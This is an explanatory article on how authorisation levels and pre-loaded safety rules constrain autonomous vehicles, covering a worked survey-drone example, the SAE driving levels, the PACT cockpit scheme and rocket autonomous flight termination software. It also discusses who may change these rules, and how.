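# Authorisation levels and pre-mission safety rules for autonomous vehicles, and who may change them

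## What is set before a mission, and by whom

An autonomous vehicle is a machine that travels by road, air, water or space and chooses at least some of its actions without a person steering it from moment to moment. Examples include self-driving cars, survey drones, uncrewed boats, some rockets and some weapons. The on-board AI is the software that chooses the actions during a mission. It may use machine learning or consist entirely of hand-written code.

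People make many of the decisions about an autonomous vehicle's behaviour before it moves. They store its limits, load a plan, and decide which steps it may take alone and which need a person's approval. Some of these settings stay fixed until the vehicle returns, but people on the ground can change others by radio during the mission, and so can the vehicle's own software. A speed limit does little to restrain an on-board AI that can change it.

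### One survey drone, four kinds of setting

In an invented example with invented figures, a surveying company sends a small drone over a quarry to measure how much stone the owner has dug out of the north pit. The surveying company is the operator, meaning the organisation that runs the vehicle on the mission. A different firm manufactured the drone.

The vehicle configuration describes one particular drone and its limits. This drone has one camera, no radar, a maximum speed of 12 metres per second and a battery threshold of 25 per cent. The mission plan contains the goals, route and tasks for one flight, here eleven parallel passes over the north pit at a height of 60 metres and then a landing. Safety rules are conditions that the software checks throughout the flight, whatever the plan contains. One rule blocks any speed above the maximum. Another keeps the drone at least 30 metres inside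 a geofence, a boundary stored as coordinates.

The authorisation level is the set of actions that the company's flight manager permits the drone to take without further approval during the survey. It does not measure the drone's ability. On the scale invented for this example, level 1 covers flying the listed passes. Level 2 adds route changes within the north pit, such as repeating a blurred pass. Level 3 adds a close descent beside the rock face, and level 4 adds choosing a different site. The flight manager grants level 2 for this survey.

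The settings depend on one another, so it is easy to lose track of who controls what. For instance, the speed rule takes its limit from the vehicle configuration, so a person or program with write access to the configuration can raise the limit from 12 to 20 without changing the rule.

### The permission check

Before the drone acts, its software compares the proposed action with both the permission and the rules. Write *s* for the current state (position, speed, battery and so on) and *a* for the action that the on-board AI proposes. The software lets *a* go ahead only if

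r(s, a) ≤ L, and g_i(s, a) ≤ 0 for every i.

Here r(s, a) is the authorisation level the action requires, and L is the level the flight manager has granted. Each g_i is the amount by which the action would exceed one safety rule's limit. It is negative below the limit, zero at the limit, and positive when the rule is broken. The drone may take the action only if it requires no higher level than L and breaks none of the rules.

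For the drone, the speed rule is g_1 = v − 12, where v is the speed in metres per second. The fence rule is g_2 = 30 − d, where d is the drone's shortest distance to the fence during the action, in metres. The 30-metre margin is the drone's stopping distance at 12 metres per second. The drone covers 6 metres in the half-second before it starts to brake, and 24 metres while it slows at 3 metres per second squared (12² ÷ (2 × 3) = 24).

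| Proposed action | Level required (level 2 granted) | Speed rule: v − 12 | Fence rule: 30 − d | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a blurred pass at 10 m/s, 45 m from the fence | 2 | −2 | −15 | Goes ahead |
| Descend beside the rock face at 3 m/s, 60 m from the fence | 3 | −9 | −30 | Waits for approval |
| Fly to the south pit at 10 m/s, never nearer than 80 m to the fence | 4 | −2 | −50 | Blocked: safe but unauthorised |
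| Fly a listed pass at 10 m/s that runs 18 m from the fence | 1 | −2 | +12 | Blocked: authorised but unsafe |

The descent is the only task in the table that the flight manager might reasonably approve on the spot. Approval raises L to 3 for that descent alone, and the software runs the check again. Approval does not change the safety rules, so a descent 20 metres from the fence would still fail, with g_2 at +10, whoever approved it.

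The trip to the south pit shows why a mission needs permission as well as safety rules. The fence runs around the whole quarry, so the drone could reach the wrong pit without hitting anything or crossing any boundary. It would then photograph ground that the client never asked about and that may belong to somebody else. Better collision avoidance would not prevent this. The pass near the fence has valid permission, because the flight manager signed it off, but it is unsafe. A planner drew it on an old map, and the drone would have too little room to stop.

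In this check, "safe" means only that the action satisfies the rules on the list. If nobody wrote a rule about the power cable across the pit, the software will approve a flight into it. The single number L is also a simplification, since a company might trust a drone to choose its own site but not want it near a rock face. Real schemes can set a level for each task, as the PACT levels do for a military pilot and the aircraft's software.

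### How this differs from the levels for self-driving cars

Carmakers and journalists use a better-known scale that classifies something else. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the current edition of an engineering body's standard vocabulary, runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the conditions are still limited, but the car can reach safety without a human driver. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, uses Waymo's driverless taxis to explain the difference between Level 4 and Level 5.

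These levels describe the roles that a design gives to the person and to the machine. The previous edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), explains that a feature's level expresses the manufacturer's design intent and cannot be established by testing. A feature designed for Level 4 therefore stays at Level 4 in a test car, even though a test driver has to supervise it on public roads and its permitted use is much narrower than its design. The same edition says that a system able to drive on every road in the United States can still count as Level 5 if the law keeps it out of Canada and Mexico.

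The permission check could not use the SAE numbers because it needs levels ranked from lowest to highest. SAE International calls its levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different divisions of work and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 3. One car may also offer several features at different levels, so the level at any moment depends on which feature is engaged. *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, a teaching wiki, conflates the two kinds of level when it introduces PACT's authorisation levels and adds that the automotive industry uses them too.

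The SAE scale would not register the flight to the wrong pit either. It covers the driving task, which includes steering, braking, and watching and responding to traffic, but not choosing where to go. Tan (2026) goes further in *Defining AI-Native Systems*, a paper about computer systems that borrows lessons from cars, and claims that a human sets the destination at every level. That is a little too strong for taxi and delivery fleets, where the scale's 2021 edition accepts that software may pick routes, times and even destinations, within purposes that a human dispatcher or a dispatching organisation has defined.

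### The operational design domain

Level 4 differs from Level 5 in its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which designers intend an automated system to work. These conditions can include weather, places, speeds, times of day and road features. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that operates only inside a military base, in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

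*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to all autonomous systems under the name "operational domain model". Developers are to define this model separately from the list of things the system can do by itself. Outside the domain, the safety of a function "is no longer assured". The model's level of detail matters. If the model for an office robot lists "walls" without saying what they are made of, the robot may meet a translucent one that its laser sensor cannot detect. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, "people" is too coarse a category, because children and adults differ in ways that affect safety.

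Suppose the drone's manufacturer designed it for daylight, dry weather and winds below 10 metres per second. The flight manager can permit less than this, and does so by confining the flight to the north pit. The flight manager could also authorise a survey at dusk, but that would widen the permission without adding any evidence that the drone is safe to fly then. The drone does not enforce the domain unless somebody builds it into the vehicle. Unless the designers add a wind sensor and a rule such as g_3 = w − 10, where w is the wind speed, the drone can still take off in a gale.

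### Three meanings of "read-only"

Makers and operators often describe safety rules as read-only on board, which can mean at least three things. Suppose a crane goes up at the quarry's eastern edge halfway through the survey, and the flight manager wants the fence moved 50 metres further in.

If "read-only" means that the on-board AI cannot change the rules, the flight manager can still send the new boundary by radio. Designers prevent the AI from changing the rules by storing them on a separate processor, or by giving the AI's program permission to read the file but not alter it. Either method guards against a faulty AI, but not against an operator who widens the boundary to finish the job sooner.

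Under a stricter arrangement, the software locks the rules at take-off and rejects every change until landing, including changes from an intruder on the radio link. The flight manager cannot move the geofence either, and can only use the commands the designers left available, such as an order to land.

The phrase may instead mean that only a key holder can change the boundary. The drone then accepts a new boundary mid-flight if the right party has cryptographically approved it. That party could be the flight manager or the manufacturer, whose office may be closed when the change is needed. How well this works depends on who holds the key and how securely they keep it.

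Locking the rules does not protect the measurements used to apply them. If a false satellite signal shifts the drone's estimated position, the software may calculate that the fence is 45 metres away when it is actually 15, and approve the action even though nobody has changed the rule.

### Checksums, signatures and secure boot

Before the vehicle relies on a rules file, its software can test whether the file is the right one. Three common tests each prove something different.

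A checksum is a short number computed from the file. The simplest kind adds up the contents. The drone's limits of 12, 30 and 25 give 67, and if a memory fault turns the 30 into 31, the total no longer matches. But two errors can cancel out, since 13, 29 and 25 also give 67. A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) catches many errors that a sum misses. It treats the file as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed pattern and keeps the remainder. A 32-bit CRC has about 4.3 billion possible values, so randomly scrambled data will match about once in 4.3 billion tries. A CRC does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits the speed limit can compute a new checksum and store it with the file, or adjust a few other bytes so that the old checksum still matches.

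A digital signature closes that gap. The approving party uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file's contents, and the vehicle checks it with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but cannot create them. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this file. It does not show that the limits in the file are sensible, since a flight manager can sign a fence with a wrong coordinate. The signer may also have stolen the key, or somebody may have reloaded an old file, such as last month's fence, whose signature is still valid. To catch an old file, the designers have to put a version number, a vehicle identity or an expiry date inside the signed file and have the software check those as well.

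Secure boot uses signatures to check the software itself. When the drone powers up, a small program that the manufacturer has fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program before starting it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the flight software. If a check fails, startup stops. Passing every check shows that the drone started with software the key holder approved, but it does not rule out bugs in that software or stop an intruder from exploiting one during the flight. Settings files are often missed because they tend to sit in a separate part of memory. Unless the approved software also checks them, a drone can start with genuine software and a forged speed limit.

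### Who can hold the power to change a rule

Tan distinguishes "occupancy", meaning who executes a decision, from "revision authority", meaning who may change how that decision comes out. The distinction applies well to vehicles. The drone's on-board AI executes thousands of steering decisions per flight and may have no authority to revise any of the limits on them.

Several parties can hold the authority to revise limits. The designer decides which limits exist and where they are stored, which affects who can change them. Tan points out that the same threshold can be an entry in a settings file or a constant inside the program. A technician at the surveying company can edit the drone's maximum speed if it is in the settings file, but if it is inside the program, only the manufacturer can change it, by issuing new software. The manufacturer may keep that power long after the sale through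 over-the-air updates, which are software or settings changes sent by radio or internet.

The operator usually sets the geofence and writes the mission plan. A regulator may set limits itself or control how others change theirs. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* quotes an industry official, Cui Dongshu, as saying that under China's new mandatory standards for cars, any update involving autonomous driving control must first pass a safety validation that includes road testing. The on-board system may also have some authority, most often over its own route. Some authority covers changes in only one direction. For example, an operator may be allowed to tighten a limit but need the manufacturer's help to loosen it.

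Five questions bring out how such arrangements differ from one vehicle to another:

1. Who writes the rules?
2. Who approves them?
3. How does the vehicle receive the rules, and what checks do people or software make on them?
4. Who can change the rules during a mission?
5. What happens when the vehicle loses contact?

The survey drone's manufacturer writes the speed rule, and a planner at the surveying company draws the geofence. The flight manager approves both, and a technician loads them by cable. The drone's software then checks the signature, and the technician compares the geofence on the screen with a map of the quarry. During the flight, the on-board AI can change only the route. The flight manager can shrink the geofence by radio but cannot enlarge it.

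If the radio fails, the flight manager loses that power and cannot approve the close descent. The software has to treat silence as a refusal and do what somebody chose beforehand, which is to wait ten seconds, climb to 80 metres and fly straight home. This instruction can conflict with another rule. If the fence bends inwards around a neighbour's house, the straight line home from the far end of the pit may cross the fence, so the operator has to decide before take-off whether the drone should go around, land where it is or cross the boundary.

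## Authorisation levels agreed with a pilot before flight

The surveying company's flight manager granted the drone one level for the whole flight. In the Cognitive Cockpit, a research project that the UK Ministry of Defence funded around 2000, a fighter pilot could instead grant a separate level for each task the aircraft's software could take over, such as jamming a radar or planning a new route home. The scheme, called PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks), runs from level 0, full pilot authority, to level 5, full system autonomy.

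The project followed an older proposal for a "safety net", which researchers had discussed since the late 1980s. It would take control from an incapacitated pilot and return it when the pilot recovered. Fast-jet pilots can black out under high acceleration or lose their sense of which way is up. This loss, called spatial disorientation, accounted for 20.2 per cent of the US Air Force's most serious accidents between 1991 and 2000 and for 60 deaths. Pilots still accepted the proposal only warily. Taylor, Brown and Dickson recall in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a paper for a NATO research symposium in April 2002, that the need to override the pilot "proved hard to sell".

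Under PACT, the pilot agrees before flight what the software may do. Taylor and colleagues call each agreement a contract, a term they borrowed from air defence crews. The pilot keeps authority over the task but lets the software carry it out.

Three pieces of software supported the contracts. The first assessed the aircraft, the threats around it and the progress of the mission. The second, the cognition monitor, estimated the pilot's workload and alertness from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and gaze direction. The third, a tasking manager, combined these assessments, tracked the mission plan and applied the level the pilot had agreed for each task.

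### Six levels for one task

PACT has three modes: commanded, assisted and automatic. The assisted mode has four levels, which Taylor and colleagues named after the categories of support that army units give one another, so that military users would find them familiar. The last column of the table shows how each level applies to a hard turn away from an incoming missile.

| Level | What the software may do | What the pilot does | The turn away from the missile |
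|---|---|---|---|
| 0, under command | Nothing | Decides and acts alone | The pilot chooses the turn and flies it |
| 1, at call | Advise, if the pilot asks | Asks for advice, decides and acts | The software suggests a direction only on request |
| 2, advisory | Advise without waiting for a request | Accepts or rejects the advice, then acts | The software suggests a direction and the pilot flies the turn |
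| 3, in support | Advise, and act if the pilot authorises it | Accepts the advice and authorises the action | The software flies the turn after the pilot says yes |
| 4, direct support | Act on its own advice unless the pilot revokes it | Revokes the action if it is wrong | The software flies the turn unless the pilot cancels it |
| 5, automatic | Act without asking | Monitors, and can interrupt | The software flies the turn and the pilot can take back the controls |

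The survey drone's levels ranked actions, whereas PACT's levels rank ways of obtaining consent for the same action. A pilot can put decoys at level 5 and route planning at level 2 on the same flight, so the permission check would need a separate level for each task instead of the single number L.

Even the system that prevents the aircraft from hitting the ground has an agreed authorisation level. In the mission that Taylor and colleagues describe, it starts at level 2, where it can warn the pilot to pull up but cannot pull the aircraft up itself. It is weaker than a safety rule because it can act only as far as the pilot has agreed.

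"Full system autonomy" is also a slightly misleading name for level 5, since the pilot can still interrupt. In Taylor and colleagues' mission, the software begins an automatic evasive turn, and the pilot takes control five seconds before the missile would hit. The name comes from *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy*, which credits its PACT diagram to *The Journey Towards Autonomy in Civil Aerospace* (2020), a paper from Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute.

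### Acting on approval and acting unless vetoed

The difference between levels 3 and 4 matters most when the pilot does not answer. Without an answer, the software does not act at level 3, which requires the pilot's approval, but goes ahead at level 4, which requires only that the pilot has not refused. Singh (2025) gives the semi-automatic mode of the Patriot air defence system as an example of the stricter rule, since the system fires only if the operator authorises the engagement.

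When a missile battery's radar appears in Taylor and colleagues' mission, the software offers to jam it. Jamming is at level 3, so nothing happens if the pilot ignores the offer. A few seconds later, the software announces that it is about to release chaff, a cloud of reflective strips that confuses radar. Chaff is at level 4 by then, so the software releases it if the pilot does nothing.

Critics of veto arrangements can argue that a pilot may have too little time to object. The radar warning comes at 16:06:30. Within nine seconds the software has offered jamming, suggested a turn, announced chaff and reported that the chaff system has failed. A pilot flying at 450 knots, a few hundred feet above the ground, may not have considered any of these, in which case the lack of a veto is weak evidence that he agreed.

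A pilot also needs advance notice to veto an action. In the storyboard, the message "About to chaff" provides this notice, but the general scheme is less clear. For level 4, Taylor and colleagues specify feedback on the action and warnings if it fails. They list advice in advance only for levels 1 to 3.

The reply is that waiting for a yes can be worse. Let *p* be the probability that the proposed action is right, *M* the cost of missing a right action, and *W* the cost of taking a wrong one. Suppose that the pilot always decides correctly when there is time to answer. The two levels then give different results only when the pilot runs out of time. Level 3 leaves the action undone, at an expected cost of *pM*, and level 4 carries it out, at an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Level 4 is the better choice if

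*pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the software is right nine times in ten. If a missed release of chaff does 1,000 units of harm, because the aircraft may be lost, and a wasted release does 1, the expected harm is 900 at level 3 and 0.1 at level 4. For dropping the external fuel tanks, level 3 is better. If a late drop does 1 unit of harm, through extra fuel use, and a wrong one does 50, because the tanks may land on somebody, the expected harm is 0.9 at level 3 and 5 at level 4. This supports granting levels task by task, since a single level would be wrong for either the chaff or the tanks.

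The pilot's speed does not appear in the inequality. It affects how often the choice of level matters, but not which level is better. The comparison rests on a weak assumption, that a pilot who has time will decide correctly. A pilot who has watched the software get fifty releases right may stop checking. The software is also more likely to be wrong in unusual situations, where the pilot needs the most time to think.

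### How the pilot sets the levels

The pilot can start from a set of preferred defaults and choose levels for particular tasks while planning the flight. In the air, the pilot can change them with switches on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or spoken commands. The software can change a level by itself, but only under rules the pilot has agreed to.

A contract contains a starting level and the permitted moves away from it. In one of the project's displays, chaff starts at level 5. Under certain circumstances, such as when less than 30 per cent of the chaff remains, the level can drop to 4, 2 or 0, but not to 3 or 1. The display shows which levels are available, and the pilot can look up what would trigger each move. The drop to 4 makes sense when stocks are low, because a chance to cancel a release is more valuable when the pilot may need the remaining chaff later.

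This arrangement depends on the pilot's foresight, because the pilot must decide before the flight how much freedom the software should have in combat. The project addresses this with contingency rules and by letting the pilot change any level in flight, but both have limits. A rule about remaining stock doesn't help when the dispenser breaks, as it does in the storyboard. The pilot looks down to restart it and misses the approaching missile until the software repeats an audio warning. A pilot in that position has no attention to spare for changing the agreed levels.

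Taylor and colleagues describe no further approval of the contracts by a commander or safety authority, and no checksum or digital signature to protect the stored levels. The pilot writes the permissions, which may be reasonable when the pilot is sitting in the aircraft and bears the risk.

### When the levels move in flight

The most delicate rules allow the software to take on more authority when it infers that the pilot is struggling. After the missile attack, the storyboard's aircraft is leaking fuel and the pilot is studying a map. The cognition monitor detects stress and a fixed gaze, the tasking manager notices that he has not carried out several agreed steps, and the aircraft begins to lose height. The software then makes five changes:

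- flight control goes from level 1 to 2;
- ground collision avoidance goes from 2 to 3;
- electronic countermeasures go from 3 to 4;
- flares, which decoy heat-seeking missiles, go from 3 to 4;
- the missile-avoidance turn goes from 3 to 2, because fuel is short.

The software gains autonomy on four tasks and loses it on one. The pilot agreed to the rules for these changes before take-off, but the software judges whether their conditions are met. If it misreads his brain activity or gaze, it could gain permissions without a new decision by him. Taylor and colleagues accept that sufficiently reliable pilot monitoring still had to be developed.

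In a worse version of the same scene, the aircraft rolls until it is nearly upside down, 1,000 feet above the ground and with its nose 18 degrees below the horizon. Flight control has risen from level 1 through levels 2 and 3 to level 4, and the software recovers the aircraft. The pilot is still allowed to revoke the recovery, but he can't if he has blacked out, so level 4 becomes level 5 in practice. If the software treated his silence as a refusal, as the survey drone's software had to when the radio failed, the aircraft would crash.

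Changes like these can confuse a crew. The pilot has to notice five messages while overloaded and then remember that, for two of the tasks, doing nothing now counts as consent instead of refusal. The storyboard is also hard to follow, because flares fire automatically at level 5 against the first missile, yet soon afterwards the software raises them from 3 to 4, and no entry records how they came down. Taylor and colleagues list poor awareness of the automation's current mode, excessive trust and fading skills among the reasons for keeping pilots involved wherever possible.

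Their remedy is to list every changed level on a page of the cockpit display. The pilot can reverse any change or ask for the reason, which in this case is "Reduced pilot capacity". Limiting the scheme to six levels also gives the pilot less to remember.

Later work supports the emphasis on explanation, though not the scheme itself. Agbeyibor (2024) studied surveillance crews working with an autonomous pilot. Participants disliked a mode in which the AI could reject their input, partly because it did not explain its decisions. They clearly liked best a mode in which the AI avoided enemy weapons and left them full authority over navigation. However, a crew may prefer an arrangement that performs worse.

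Shively (2015), in slides on automation, relays advice from the US Defense Science Board to stop focusing on levels of autonomy. Shively wants people to move between levels flexibly and transparently as the mission, the weather and the operator's condition change. PACT already allowed this, so the criticism applies better to schemes that fix one level in advance. A trial could have measured whether a pilot under fire could keep track of changes in level.

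### One demonstration and one named pilot

There is little evidence that PACT works. The project held its final demonstration for the Ministry of Defence at Farnborough on 23 March 2001. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a test pilot, flew the scripted mission "successfully and repeatedly", according to Taylor and colleagues. The aircraft was a fictional carrier-based jet of 2015 to 2020, so the flights were simulated.

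Taylor and colleagues do not report the number of runs, reaction times or errors. They say that the mission was too hard for a pilot without such help, but they describe no flights without it for comparison. They report O'Dell flying only the missile defence and the search for a new route. The disorientation scenes, in which the software raises its own authorisation level, were added to the script to illustrate a proposal. Their conclusion refers to "provably correct" plans, but the paper contains no proof.

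The demonstration shows that engineers could build the scheme and that a skilled pilot could operate it, but not that an ordinary squadron pilot would set sensible levels or notice when they changed. Researchers are still studying this question. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, a conference paper on a testbed for pilots and AI, treats the autonomy relationship between the two as the essential thing to master.

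### From the cockpit to uncrewed aircraft

Most of the Cognitive Cockpit team moved to QinetiQ, a British defence company, and adjustable permission soon appeared in its work on combat drones. In *The human-machine partnership in UCAV operations*, White (2001) cites Taylor's papers on PACT and calls for a command interface with variable autonomy. White argues that how decisions are divided between operator and drone depends on political constraints as well as the drone's intelligence. A government may therefore deny a drone permission to release weapons even when the drone is technically able to do so.

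FlightGlobal's *Qinetiq will demonstrate MoD-funded programme in 2007* describes the first of the flight trials that followed, in which an operator in the rear cabin of a BAC One-Eleven airliner controlled it as though it were a drone attacking a moving target. The flight crew stayed in the cockpit for safety. GeoConnexion's *World first as fast jet pilot directs multiple UAV* (2007) reports that in spring 2007 the operator was the pilot of a Tornado fighter, who directed the One-Eleven and three simulated drones while flying his own aircraft.

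FlightGlobal reports that the pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, ranked the targets and then authorised the aircraft to coordinate mock bombing missions among themselves. This resembles level 3, but a single approval covered a whole attack by several aircraft. The larger the task, the more decisions the pilot approves without seeing them. Like the 2001 demonstration, the trial showed that the arrangement could work, with one named pilot and no reported comparison.

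PACT's documented links to NATO are modest and do not show that the alliance adopted the levels. NATO's research organisation published the 2002 paper, and in a later QinetiQ trial a Banshee drone and a crewed jet exchanged messages in the format of Link 16, NATO's standard tactical data link. QinetiQ ran the trial with Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, and describes it as the UK's first teaming of a crewed jet with an autonomous jet drone. The Banshee also worked alongside several simulated Banshees.

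A pilot in the cockpit may fail to veto an action because they are busy or unconscious. Relying on a veto is riskier when the pilot is remote, because the radio link may also have failed. At level 4 the drone would still act, unless its designers had made a working link a condition of acting. The Banshee had a further protection that did not depend on a reply from anyone. According to Joint Forces, built-in safety systems could override its autonomy to keep it inside a safe operating area.

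## Rocket flight termination rules loaded before launch

The safety systems on the Banshee drone could override its autonomy without waiting for anyone's reply. Many rockets carry a more drastic safeguard, an autonomous flight termination system. If the rocket breaks rules that people loaded before launch, the system ends the flight, usually by blowing the rocket apart or shutting off its engines, and nobody on the ground takes part in the decision. A stray rocket may carry tonnes of fuel towards a town, and breaking it up over the sea stops it from getting there under power.

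Under the older arrangement, an officer on the ground watches the rocket's path and can send a radio command to set off the explosives. The officer works for a range, the organisation that runs a launch area, tracks what flies from it and protects the people nearby. General Jay Raymond, then head of US Air Force Space Command, called SpaceX's Falcon 9 launch of 19 February 2017 the first on which "we've used" an autonomous system (*SpaceX Launch Pioneered Autonomous Termination System*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2017).

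Raymond later made such systems compulsory. In a memo of 13 November 2019, he called the ranges a limited resource in increasing demand (Defense Daily, 2020). The US Space Force inherited the order when it was created five weeks later. Companies launching from the Eastern Range in Florida or the Western Range in California had until 1 October 2025 to switch. Space Launch Delta 30 (SLD 30), which runs the Western Range, says the reasons are resilience, lower costs and capacity. According to an early progress report by Defense Daily, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, had approved autonomous systems on rockets from SpaceX, Rocket Lab and Virgin Orbit, but United Launch Alliance's Atlas and Delta rockets had none.

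The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (RCC 319-25, 2025) is the common rulebook of the US test ranges. It allows an autonomous system to replace the radio command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range.

### Three pieces of software

The Mission Data Load is the file of safety rules for one mission. The Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) evaluates those rules during the flight. The Wrapper is the launch company's own program, which feeds sensor data to CASS and carries out its commands. A NASA technical bulletin describes the same three parts and adds guidelines for certifying them on rockets that carry people.

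People write the rules in XML, a text format that labels each item. Cherry and Russett's *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison* lists ten sections in the first release's rules file, including the launch point, the tracking sensors, the events that mark each stage's ignition and burnout, the boundaries on the map, and the rules themselves. That release has two classes of rule. Terminate rules state when to destroy the rocket, and safing rules state when to turn off the ability to destroy it, because a rocket that has reached orbit no longer threatens the towns along its path. The Range Commanders Council requires at least two different conditions, such as time of flight and altitude, to be met before any automatic safing.

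On the pad, the Wrapper gives CASS access to the file. CASS verifies it with a 16-bit CRC checksum, then checks that its format and content make sense. The Wrapper connects the tracking sensors and switches on rule processing. At lift-off, it supplies two separate signals that the rocket has left the ground. From then on, it calls CASS at regular intervals, and at each call CASS reads new sensor data and evaluates the rules. The Wrapper then reads the state of the destruct command and acts on it.

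CASS can trigger the explosives only through the Wrapper. If the Wrapper passes on stale positions or fails to act on a destruct command, correct rules and a correct evaluation will not prevent a failure. Certifying CASS once therefore does not certify the whole system on any particular rocket.

CASS reads the rules before launch, and the Wrapper duties that Cherry and Russett list do not include sending new ones in flight. The range, the launch company and the rocket's guidance computer therefore cannot change the rules after launch unless somebody adds a way to send new ones. From the second release, the rule writers can make a boundary expand as the rocket climbs or shrink around a landing site, but they write the table that governs this movement before launch.

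### One boundary rule, with invented numbers

Suppose a rocket flies east over the sea, and a coastline runs parallel to its planned track, 60 kilometres to the north. The rule writers draw a boundary 40 kilometres north of the track. The rule is to terminate the flight if the rocket's predicted impact point lies beyond that boundary.

The predicted impact point is where the rocket would land if its engines stopped now. In the simplest calculation, which ignores air resistance and treats the Earth as flat, a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *u* takes

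*t* = (*u* + √(*u*² + 2*gh*)) / *g*

seconds to come down, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At a height of 30 kilometres and a climb of 800 metres per second, *t* is about 195 seconds.

A steering fault has pushed this rocket 2 kilometres north of its track and given it a northward speed of 195 metres per second. If its thrust stopped now, it would fall for 195 seconds and land 2 + (0.195 × 195) = about 40 kilometres north of the track, which is on the boundary, although the rocket itself is still close to the track. The fault is still adding 10 metres per second to the northward speed every second, so each extra second of thrust moves the impact point another 1.95 kilometres towards the coast.

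CASS uses a timer to avoid destroying the rocket at the first bad reading. The timer counts up while the termination condition is true and down while it is false. The rule writers choose the timer values at which the termination command becomes "ready" and then activates. In this example, CASS evaluates the rule every 0.1 seconds, and the command becomes ready at 0.4 seconds and activates at 0.8. With steady readings, the system acts 0.8 seconds after the impact point crosses the line. The table shows what happens when 0.2 seconds of contrary readings interrupt the count.

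| Time since crossing | Reading | Timer at the end | Command at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | Beyond the boundary | 0.5 s | Ready |
| 0.5 to 0.7 s | Inside the boundary | 0.3 s | Off |
| 0.7 to 1.2 s | Beyond the boundary | 0.8 s | Activated |

A longer wait filters out more false alarms but lets the impact point travel further. Let *v* be the speed of the impact point, *T* the wait, *e* the time the explosives need to stop the thrust, *s* the distance over which debris may scatter towards the shore, and *D* the distance from the boundary to the shore. The coast is protected if

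*v*(*T* + *e*) + *s* ≤ *D*.

With *e* at 0.2 seconds and *s* at 12 kilometres, a wait of 0.8 seconds uses about 14 of the 20 kilometres. The longest wait the rule writers could allow is 3.9 seconds. They also have to allow for gaps in tracking, which the Range Commanders Council's recommended text limits to three seconds. If the impact point crossed the boundary at the start of a three-second gap and the timer started only when the gap ended, the total delay would be 4 seconds and debris could fall 19.8 kilometres past the boundary, just short of the beach.

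The timer filters out brief glitches well. If one reading in a hundred were wrong at random, the chance that all eight readings in a given run were wrong would be one in 10¹⁶. But real faults tend to last, and the timer can't filter out a satellite receiver error that persists for a full second. The rule writers rely on several sensors to handle such faults.

From its second release, CASS applies a copy of the rule to each chosen sensor, ignores sensors with invalid data, and takes a majority vote. A full vote needs at least three valid sensors, so the rule writers must specify in advance what happens with fewer. With two, they can require both to show a violation or accept either one. With none, they can set the result to "terminate" or "do not terminate". The Range Commanders Council requires at least two independent tracking sources, so a rocket with only two sensors would depend on the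 two-sensor setting for the whole flight.

In choosing these settings, the rule writers have to decide what the software should do when no answer comes, which is also the question that separated PACT's levels 3 and 4. A rocket that has lost all its sensors may be otherwise healthy, so destroying it could be unnecessary, but letting it fly on endangers the town if its engines are also failing. As a compromise, the rule writers can let it fly on for what range staff call green time, the period for which an untracked rocket could fly before it might endanger a protected area. The third release of CASS can calculate this period in flight from the boundaries, so a rocket far out to sea gets longer to recover its tracking than one near the coast.

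### From draft to launch day

The launch company, which knows how its rocket flies and how it is likely to fail, writes the rules with the range's safety staff, who know where people live and how much risk the range will accept. SLD 30's document index includes a timeline for a "validation campaign" for each Mission Data Load, a template of test cases, and an introduction to CHERRY, an analysis tool for CASS. The next table shows the steps in order and who usually does each one.

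| Step | Who does it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| XML draft | Range and company together | Disagreement about boundaries, waits and votes |
| Simulated flights | Range analysts | A rule that destroys a normal flight or misses a failed one |
| Monte Carlo runs | Range analysts | Trouble from unusual mixtures of wind, thrust and sensor error |
| Company tests | Launch company | Mistakes in the range's picture of the rocket |
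| File comparison | Both | Any difference between the file they tested and the file for flight |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Company, with range review | Timing or memory faults on the real termination unit |
| End-to-end test | Company, with range review | Broken connections between sensors, unit and firing circuit |
| Loading and CRC check | Company loads, range confirms | A damaged or wrong file |

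A Monte Carlo run is a simulated flight with randomly varied conditions. Analysts run thousands because a rule may work in ordinary weather and fail only when, say, a strong crosswind coincides with a weak engine. The number they need depends on the claim they want to make. If the true chance of a wrongful termination is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*, so roughly 3,000 runs without a wrongful termination support the claim that the chance is below one in 1,000. That claim applies only to the simulated rocket, because more runs will not reveal an error in the thrust figures that every run shares.

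The file comparison matters because two teams can convert the same XML text with slightly different versions of a tool and end up with different files. If the files match bit for bit, both teams' results apply to the same rules.

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers load the file into a real termination unit on a bench and feed it sensor signals from a simulated flight. The end-to-end test covers the chain from the sensors to the point where the firing signal would reach the explosives. The Range Commanders Council requires the whole system, including tracking, to be testable in its final flight configuration.

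Suppose the range learns of a new gas platform three weeks before launch and moves one corner of the boundary by 5 kilometres. Only two numbers change in the XML, but the converted file and its CRC also change, so every earlier result is for a file that will not be flown. Both parties have to rebuild the file and compare it again. They also have to rerun the simulations and Monte Carlo flights that the boundary could affect, load the new file into the hardware and repeat the bench tests. The range might accept the earlier wiring test, since the wiring hasn't changed.

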